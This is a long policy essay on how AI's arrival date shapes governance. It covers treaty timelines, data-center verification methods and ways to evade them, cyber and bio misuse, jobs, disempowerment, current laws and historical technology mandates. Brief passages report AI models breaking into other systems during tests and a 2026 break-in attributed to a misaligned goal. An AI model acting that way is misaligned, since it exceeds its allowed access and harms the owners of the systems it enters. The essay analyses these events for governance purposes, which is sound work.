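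| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 | About 2055 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | April 1954 | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 72 | 2099 at the earliest |

Only the new IAEA would exist by the end of 2030, and it would not inspect anything until about 2035. Three of the five would be in force by 2045. The chemical weapons treaty would be about ten years late.

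A more recent example is the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which governments agreed to hold in 2013. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, with a two-year deadline. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left the question open, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). At that pace, negotiators of an AI treaty would start drafting in late 2039 and finish in late 2041. If ratification took as long as it did for chemical weapons, the treaty would take effect in 2046.

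These calculations depend on the starting date we choose. The United States first proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and if we count from then, the IAEA took 11 years instead of 3.6. People have been proposing international agencies for AI since at least 2023, so some of the time needed may already have passed. The table also leaves out failures. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons still has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001.

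Two governments can negotiate an agreement faster than a hundred can. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear missiles in November 1969, and their first agreements took effect in October 1972. A narrow US-China deal on AI could therefore be ready by 2030 if both governments wanted one.

Treaties can last a long time once in force. The four in the table that took effect have been in force for a combined 190 years or so, and none has collapsed. This suggests a yearly risk of collapse well below the 5% used earlier for a fragile measure, though famous treaties are mostly the ones that lasted. A treaty can also survive without achieving its purpose everywhere. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

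### What more time would improve

Better verification is the best reason to expect agreement to get easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large data centers are doing. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

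With the sensors, a data center would keep a record of its work, and inspectors would repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. They would then compare the total recorded work with the power the center had used, to see whether enough computing time was missing for a forbidden training run. If a center with 10,000 H100 chips could account for 95% of a year's work, the missing 5% would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 16 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

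Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could start physical inspections immediately but that most of the technical tools need years of research first. One device that monitors a chip from outside could probably be ready for existing chips within two years. They also like the simpler idea of giving a group of perhaps 128 chips fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

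Baker and colleagues expect the methods that rely on people to be available soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. They think governments will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, inspectors would have to rely mostly on visits, interviews and intelligence. By 2045, they could have devices that rival governments had spent ten years trying to break.

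Shared scientific assessments also take years to earn trust. The Montreal Protocol first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1992 that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. AI is harder to assess because so much depends on systems that don't exist yet. The UN's new scientific panel on AI warned in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

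A later date also leaves more time for a frightening event to change politicians' minds. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Within 17 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism. If there is a 10% chance each year of an AI accident on that scale, the chance of at least one is 34% over four years and 85% over eighteen.

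Smaller accidents may not be enough to make governments agree on binding international rules. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Five months after the break-in, governments had not agreed on any binding international rule in response. A larger accident could also divide governments if each blamed the other's AI.

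### What more time would make harder

In 2026 an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's leading developers. By 2045 several more countries may have the chips and skills to build dangerous systems. If each government whose consent is essential has an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 64% with two governments and 26% with six. Governments can reduce this problem by starting with a small group of signatories. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day, but every UN member has since joined, partly because members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members.

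Cheating also gets easier as training becomes more efficient. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for violations that use thousands of chips for several months. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 120 in four years. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at spreading one run across many sites, which would let a cheating government use several small data centers instead of one large one. Inspectors could have excellent devices by 2035 and still not know where to install them. The problem is smaller if transformative AI needs far more computing power than today's models, since the most dangerous projects would then remain large enough to find.

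Governments change too. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty without nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. Policy on AI has changed faster. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign a much vaguer statement.

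Industries that grow for twenty years have more to lose from a treaty and more money to lobby against it. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if a treaty stops them from building more powerful models. By the 2040s, hospitals, banks and armies may also depend on AI and oppose rules that could interrupt their use of it.

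Twenty years without a catastrophe could make all this worse, because voters and ministers lose interest in dangers that don't arrive. But urgency can return, as it did in Britain, which refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in 2025 and is now leading the effort for an agreement.

More time makes a treaty easier to verify but not necessarily easier to sign. Engineers make steady progress on verification when they have funding, whereas political opportunities tend to come suddenly and pass quickly. If transformative AI arrived in the 2040s, governments would probably have several such opportunities, and they could make better use of a later one if the technical work were already done.

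### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

The UN has moved quickly on research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, days before the first Dialogue. The second will take place on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its chairs must seek agreement on priorities before a UN review that September, but governments still disagree about the scope and form of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

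The UN's AI panel could contribute mainly by shortening the first step, in which governments agree on the facts. It doesn't inspect anyone or recommend particular policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that the panel must be both scientifically credible and politically acceptable, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to maintain this balance.

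*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the organization's founding agreement on July 16, 2026, a year after China proposed it. This was faster than any treaty in the table, but the United States is not a founding member. Countries can sign such an agreement quickly because it requires little of them beyond support for broad aims, which here are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

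Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and quickly report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. G20 agreements are political promises, not treaties, so the compact could be ready within a year but would not give inspectors a legal right to enter a data center.

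Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. American support looks unlikely for now. In September, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In November, President Trump rejected global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen where China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi can take that position more easily while nobody is asking to inspect Chinese data centers. American resistance could last for most of the time available if transformative AI arrives by 2030, but if it arrives in the 2040s, at least two more presidents will have a chance to change the policy.

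### Preparations that pay off at any date

Scientists began designing a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests in 1976, eighteen years before formal negotiations on the test-ban treaty started. The treaty is still not in force, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The network and the organization that runs it cost roughly $130 million a year. Governments could develop AI verification the same way, by paying for devices now and inviting rivals to try to break them. Even half-finished devices would help if a crisis made a deal possible in 2029, and by 2045 the devices could be thoroughly tested.

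Friendly countries could practice inspecting one another's data centers before anyone asks China to take part. Britain and Japan, for example, could each let the other's inspectors check a training run while the host tries to hide something from them. The inspectors would learn which tricks work, and could also use their skills to enforce national laws. This wouldn't require a treaty, though companies would want strong guarantees that visitors could not copy their models.

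Participants in a 2025 meeting at the US Capitol looked for steps that make sense on any timeline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists several, including independent testing by governments, ways for companies to report incidents, and closer coordination with allies that supply chips and chipmaking equipment. Rival governments could also agree to warn each other about AI accidents that cross borders, which would require much less trust than a cap on training.

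Diplomats can also start drafting the treaty text. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so several times. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for its technical limits, because a limit set in 2027 could be useless by 2035. It should also avoid the test-ban treaty's mistake of giving dozens of countries a veto over its entry into force. Diplomats could keep a draft that settled these points ready for the next crisis, but experts would have to update its technical parts every year or two.

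## Governing twenty years of powerful AI

Treaties and government projects are mostly meant to prepare for transformative AI, but people also have to live with the AI that comes before it. Today's models already find flaws in software, do skilled office work and write persuasive arguments. They will spread and improve during the interim period, when AI is powerful and widely used but not yet transformative. This period will be short if transformative AI arrives in 2029, but if it arrives in 2045, a child who starts school next year will probably have finished university by then.

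Plans written for an early arrival date offer little guidance for these years. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh looks only two or three years ahead and recommends a temporary joint committee of Congress, more AI experts in the executive branch, a registry of AI chips and a way to restrict data centers to running approved models. These measures would help the United States reach a deal with China, but they would not help a hospital after hackers lock its computers. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable if the decisive years are 2027 to 2029, but it would be a serious omission in a plan for two decades.

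### How a small yearly risk adds up

As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. The total risk is then 1.5% over three years (1 − 0.995^3) and 9.5% over twenty (1 − 0.995^20).

The twenty-year total depends heavily on whether defenses improve. It falls to 4.3% if they cut the yearly risk by a tenth each year, and rises to 25% if attackers gain an advantage and the yearly risk grows by a tenth each year. Over three years, these trends make little difference, giving totals of 1.3% and 1.6%. The longer period also makes slow defenses worthwhile. A defense that takes five years to build and then halves the yearly risk prevents nothing by 2029, but it lowers the twenty-year total from 9.5% to 6.1%.

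The true risk may be smaller. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates for catastrophes other than an AI takeover are two to three percentage points higher if AI research is automated in 2045 instead of 2027, which implies an extra risk of 0.1% to 0.2% a year. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such estimates because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They are right that nobody should rely on the 0.5%. But any small, constant yearly risk adds up to more than six times as much over twenty years as over three.

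### Adaptation buffers

Governments can slow the spread of dangerous AI or reduce the harm it does once it has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach adaptation. It argues that slowing the spread gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced AI, and that doing so blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why slowing access can't work for long. She distinguishes the most advanced AI of the moment from AI with a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The most advanced AI always takes a huge amount of computing power to train, so governments can keep track of who builds it. But training AI to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. If training methods become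 three times as efficient and hardware 30% cheaper each year, a $100 million training run will cost a little over $1 million after three years and about $16,000 after six.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new capabilities, or by forecasting a capability early enough to start preparing before it appears.

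The buffer may last a few months at most, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, it let selected organizations use the model to fix their software first. Two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that 217 flaws on Anthropic's public list of those found by AI were marked as fixed, and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

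A late arrival brings more buffers, but each would be longer only if AI progress as a whole slowed down. Twenty years could produce dozens of dangerous capabilities, each a few months away from wide availability. Work on defenses that take years to build therefore has to start before anyone knows exactly which capability they will face. Toner admits that several new threats at once could overwhelm defenders, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much more dangerous. She does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI that tries to take over.

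The table applies the distinction to four problems.

| Problem | Ways to slow access | Ways to build resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Give defenders the strongest models first | Patch faster, replace old systems, practice recovery |
| Biological misuse | Delay open release of models that could help attackers | Screen DNA orders, monitor disease, stockpile masks, develop broad vaccines |
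| Work and income | Reserve some tasks for licensed people | Wage insurance, benefits that don't depend on an employer, broader taxes |
| Loss of human influence | Require legislators to approve major government uses of AI | Protect the free press, keep AI suppliers competing, keep officials who can refuse orders |

### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that no model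 had broken into even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a company with alert staff might do better.

Clubic reported in November that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Because that share has held steady while the total doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as in 2025.

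On November 3, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as sharply as the number of new flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to exploit well-known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Fixing those weaknesses could have stopped many of the attacks, while limits on the newest models would have stopped few.

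Defenders are slower than attackers to use AI, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official cited in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He cites a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try anything, while a hospital has to make sure that a repair won't switch off its scanners. Hospitals will replace most of their current equipment over twenty years, so this disadvantage should shrink if they insist on equipment that its makers will keep updating.

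Encryption shows the value of starting early. By December 3, 2026, three US agencies and eight technology companies had called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in codebreaking (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). The US government began looking for such methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, so companies now have to hurry but have methods ready to install.

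### Biological misuse

In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards to new models because neither company could rule out that its models would provide such help.

Software companies learn from the attacks they face every day, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Delaying access to dangerous AI capabilities, even briefly, is therefore more valuable for biology than for hacking. But the delay won't last until 2045, when people may be able to run far more capable models at home.

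Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker needs besides information. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every request, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could test both safeguards by trying to get around them. These checks help whether or not the attacker uses AI, but they may weaken over time as laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA.

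Toner suggests measures such as monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. A universal flu vaccine is unlikely by 2029 but plausible by 2045. Stockpiles are quicker to build but easy to neglect. The United States handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not fully replace them, so it ran short in 2020. If masks last about five years, a stockpile bought in 2027 would need to be replaced three times by 2045. Those replacements would probably fall to several governments that had never had to use the stockpile.

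### Work and income

AI has changed the labor market less than its abilities might suggest. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that US growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Fortune reported in December, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 16% of employees said they used AI at work every day.

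Suppose AI eventually eliminates 30% of today's jobs. If this takes three years, 10% of today's jobs disappear each year. If it takes twenty, 1.5% disappear each year, which is less than the roughly 2.5% of workers who retire each year after a forty-year career. Employers could then make most of the cuts by not replacing people who leave.

That works only if the losses are spread out. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2021 that the American areas hit hardest by Chinese imports still had lower employment in 2019, although the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010. If AI hit a few occupations or cities that hard, even twenty years might not be enough for them to recover.

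Licensing rules can protect some workers by keeping AI out of their field. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) objects to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A two-year delay might give workers time to retrain, but a twenty-year ban would deny the public cheaper and safer services.

Wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, helps workers without blocking AI. Governments would also need new sources of money. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so if AI reduced total wages, revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Saving in advance would cover little of the gap. If the United States put 0.5% of GDP a year into a fund that earned 5% after inflation, while the economy grew by 2%,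 the fund would reach about 13% of GDP in twenty years. Paying out 4% of the fund each year would give people about 0.5% of GDP, so most of the money would have to come from taxes on profits or consumption.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions would have less and less reason to serve people if AI replaced them in these roles, even if no AI disobeyed orders.

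Soldiers and civil servants limit what a president can do because their values and interests often differ from the president's, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out. But an AI workforce might carry out any order. LawAI proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

A gradual loss of human control would be hard to notice, because no single year's change would look like one. If an agency replaced 5% of its remaining staff with AI every year, 86% of its original staff would be left after three years, but only 36% after twenty. By then, few people would know how to do the work themselves.

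Measures that protect against hackers and terrorists can make this problem worse. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that American officials are considering restricting open models, reserving some frontier models for trusted partners, and moving control of AI policy toward intelligence agencies. These steps might stop some attackers, but they would leave fewer outsiders with AI good enough to check the government's actions. That drawback is small if the restrictions last a few months for each new capability, but large if they stay in place until 2045.

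### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest program for a long interim period. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They think the largest effects will take decades, because new methods have to become useful products and organizations then have to change how they work. They do not try to predict what comes afterwards, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have predicted computers.

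Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building knowledge and capacity, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts in government
- preparing specific defenses, such as early-warning systems, reports of harm and protection for whistleblowers
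- spreading power, by encouraging competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens to AI, but concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Open models stay in circulation once released, but this matters less if transformative AI arrives late, because a model from 2028 will be badly outdated by 2045. Governments mainly need to be able to stop new open releases before a transformative system appears.

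Events in 2026 have supported parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's program and weakened the case for others. AI has affected jobs slowly, as they predicted, and the attacks the NCSC reported in November fit their warning that attackers would get capable models anyway. But their confidence that defenders would benefit at least as much from AI looks premature. In May they pointed out that automated tools had been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders had learned to use them. They also accepted that AI might upset the balance again and that hospitals, schools and power grids were at real risk.

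Their view of misalignment has held up worst. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discussed. They argued that an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks, and that people would redesign it before trusting it with important ones. But the models that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with important tasks.

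Since then the program has moved somewhat closer to its critics' views. In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani launched STABL, a research organization. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close it is to improving itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. They still believe people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

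In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that its economic effects have been ordinary so far but thinks its unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such action restricts people before they have done any harm, often bypasses ordinary lawmaking and tends to expand. They cite the US government's abandoned attempts to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking. Their reply is stronger against permanent limits on access than against a delay of a few months, which they are willing to consider.

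Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, thinks *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but expects events to refute its predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for a gradual path to something like AGI over a few decades, if that is what *AI as Normal Technology* predicts.

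The program's biggest practical weakness is that resilience depends on thousands of organizations. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but legislators have to fund better security for every school and power company. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. Twenty years would give the government time to improve, but preparation lapses easily, as the unreplaced masks show.

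### The laws in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers. The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state.

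The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. New York's AI law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is about as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic together take in every five minutes.

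Audits and incident reports suit a long interim period, because they become more useful as they accumulate. By the end of 2045, Illinois would have 18 years of audits to compare. But incident reporting works only if companies report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that unclear rules may be partly responsible.

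These laws cover too few developers to work unchanged for twenty years. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. As training gets cheaper, small companies will be able to build models as dangerous as today's largest without earning $500 million a year. The state laws also may not last, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

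A larger gap is that all four laws mainly regulate AI developers. They don't pay for a hospital's new computers, support people who lose their jobs or make laboratories check DNA orders. Governments would need separate laws and budgets for these, and could pass most of them without mentioning AI.

### Whether present harms crowd out preparation

People who worry about transformative AI fear that scams, job losses and cyberattacks will take up all the attention that governments give to AI. The best evidence on this kind of distraction concerns the reverse effect, whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity did not make them less concerned about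 its present harms. But people can worry about both problems more easily than an agency can fund work on both, because money it spends on one is not available for the other.

Much of the work of governing powerful AI in the years before transformative AI also prepares governments for its arrival. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they must start before it arrives. Officials who investigate AI-assisted break-ins in 2028 will learn skills that they or their successors will need in 2045. A country that has suffered an engineered pandemic or lost its free press by then will be worse prepared, even if it has planned extensively for superintelligence.

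Other work on current problems does compete with preparation for transformative AI. Wage insurance does nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and experts who spend all their time on fraud will not notice whether AI has begun to automate its own development. Urgent problems usually get priority, and new ones will arise every month during a long interim period. A government institute with 200 technical staff could give 20 of them a separate budget and no duty to respond to current incidents. This would slow its other work by about a tenth, and the 20 would need to rotate back into that work regularly to keep up with the systems people were using.

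## Policies written for technologies that came late

Governments have often set dates for technologies that then arrived late or never. The four policies in the table show the harm a wrong date can do and what can survive it. Because all four are cases of lateness, they can't be used to judge how often official dates are wrong. The table leaves out successes such as the catalytic converter, which came into use in 1975 although automakers had often said that stricter exhaust limits were unachievable. All four policies also tried to speed a technology up, whereas many AI policies try to slow one down or make it safer.

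| Policy | Target | Result at the target date | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation computers (Japan, 1982) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge, for use in the 1990s | Working machines that nobody could sell | Trained engineers and shared research |
| Fusion act (US, 1980) | A test device by 1990 and a power plant around 2000 | Neither existed | Experiments and trained physicists |
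| Cellulosic fuel quotas (US, 2007) | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | A quota of 0.63 billion gallons | An industry that mostly makes a different fuel |
| Zero-emission cars (California, 1990) | 10% of new cars in 2003 | No quota in force | A large market for electric cars, about 20 years later |

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers for "knowledge information processing", which the ministry expected to be a major use of computers in the 1990s. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Computer companies lent staff to a central institute, which chose to use logic programming, in which programmers write facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and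 to build special machines to run it.

The institute did build the machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models, one with 512 processors. But ordinary computers were improving so quickly that specialized ones had little advantage. According to *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992), most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of competitive hardware the main failure.

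Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project's purpose was to do basic research, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is only partly convincing. Shapiro (1992), another evaluator, had listed the goals ten years earlier, and they included original research and national prestige, but also systems suitable for the major applications of the next decade.

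The most lasting results of Japan's Fifth Generation project were people and ideas. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers the spread of new knowledge the project's most important effect but doubts that the project is a model for later ones. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European governments responded by changing how they organized computing research.

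### A fusion plant by 2000

Magnetic fusion would generate electricity by joining light atoms in a very hot gas that magnets hold in place. The U.S. *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for a test device by 1990 and a demonstration power plant at the turn of the century. When President Carter signed it, he spoke of "considerable confidence" that controlled fusion could be achieved (Carter, 1980). Physics Today reported that the Energy Department had called an earlier version of the bill unrealistically ambitious.

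In the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, Congress declared that a lack of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. It wanted funding to rise by 25% in each of two years and to double within seven, but the act did not provide the money. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), an audit for Congress, found that the 1983 budget was $466 million, 24% below the level set out in the act. By then the Energy Department had dropped both the test device and the power plant. It planned a single reactor of intermediate size instead, but never built that either.

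Because the money never came, nobody can say whether the dates were achievable. GAO thought decades would probably pass before anyone knew whether fusion could be commercial. Physicists learned a lot from Princeton's $314 million reactor, but it never produced as much power as it consumed, which the department had hoped it would do by 1986. Congress did not withdraw the goal, and the U.S. Code (2024) still called for a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century".

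### Sixteen billion gallons of cellulosic fuel

Companies make cellulosic biofuel from grass, wood and crop waste instead of corn. In 2007, when hardly anyone was producing it commercially, Congress required 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel for 2022, including 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects cellulosic production to fall short of that fuel's quota for a year, the law requires it to cut the quota to match and to offer credits that fuel companies can buy instead of the fuel. The credits cost $2.23 each for 2021, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA sets prices for 2021, 2022 cellulosic waiver credits*.

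EPA cut the final quota for 2022 to 0.63 billion gallons, about 4% of the original figure. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found that the country had missed the law's target for all renewable fuel every year since 2014. Several large cellulosic plants failed, including one that DuPont opened in Iowa in 2015 and closed two years later.

Even the reduced cellulosic quota relied mostly on another fuel, gas from landfills and farm waste, which EPA decided in 2014 to count. An industry group quoted in Biofuels Digest's *EPA releases renewable fuel volumes* said that this gas consistently supplied more than 95% of the fuel used to meet the quota. The industry producing the gas kept growing, and the quota for 2023 was 840 million gallons. When refiners asked for a partial waiver because of a shortfall, EPA (2024) refused.

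### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the largest automakers to make 2% of their new cars in the state emission-free from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, found that the board's staff expected an electric car to cost $1,350 more than a gasoline one, or at most $3,500 more, but had not studied whether people would buy one. One board member warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months and moved to drop the mandate, but nobody seconded his motion.

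The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest* describes what followed. In 1996 the board removed every quota for the years before 2003, and automakers promised to supply more than 1,800 electric cars. In 1998 it let very clean gasoline cars meet part of the 10%. In 2001 it reduced the early quotas again but raised the final one to 16% by 2018. Automakers sued, and a federal judge blocked the rules. In 2003 the board postponed the start to 2005 and offered a second way to comply, based on hydrogen fuel cells. It expected automakers to make 50,000 fuel-cell cars between 2015 and 2017, a forecast that also proved far too optimistic.

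Early assessments of the mandate were harsh. Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002), in *Driving Emissions to Zero*, thought battery cars were unlikely to become an affordable way to cut pollution soon. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the mandate had done little to improve batteries and that its frequent changes might have slowed innovation. But the mandate did have side effects. Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, writes that Toyota developed the hybrid Prius partly in response to American rules.

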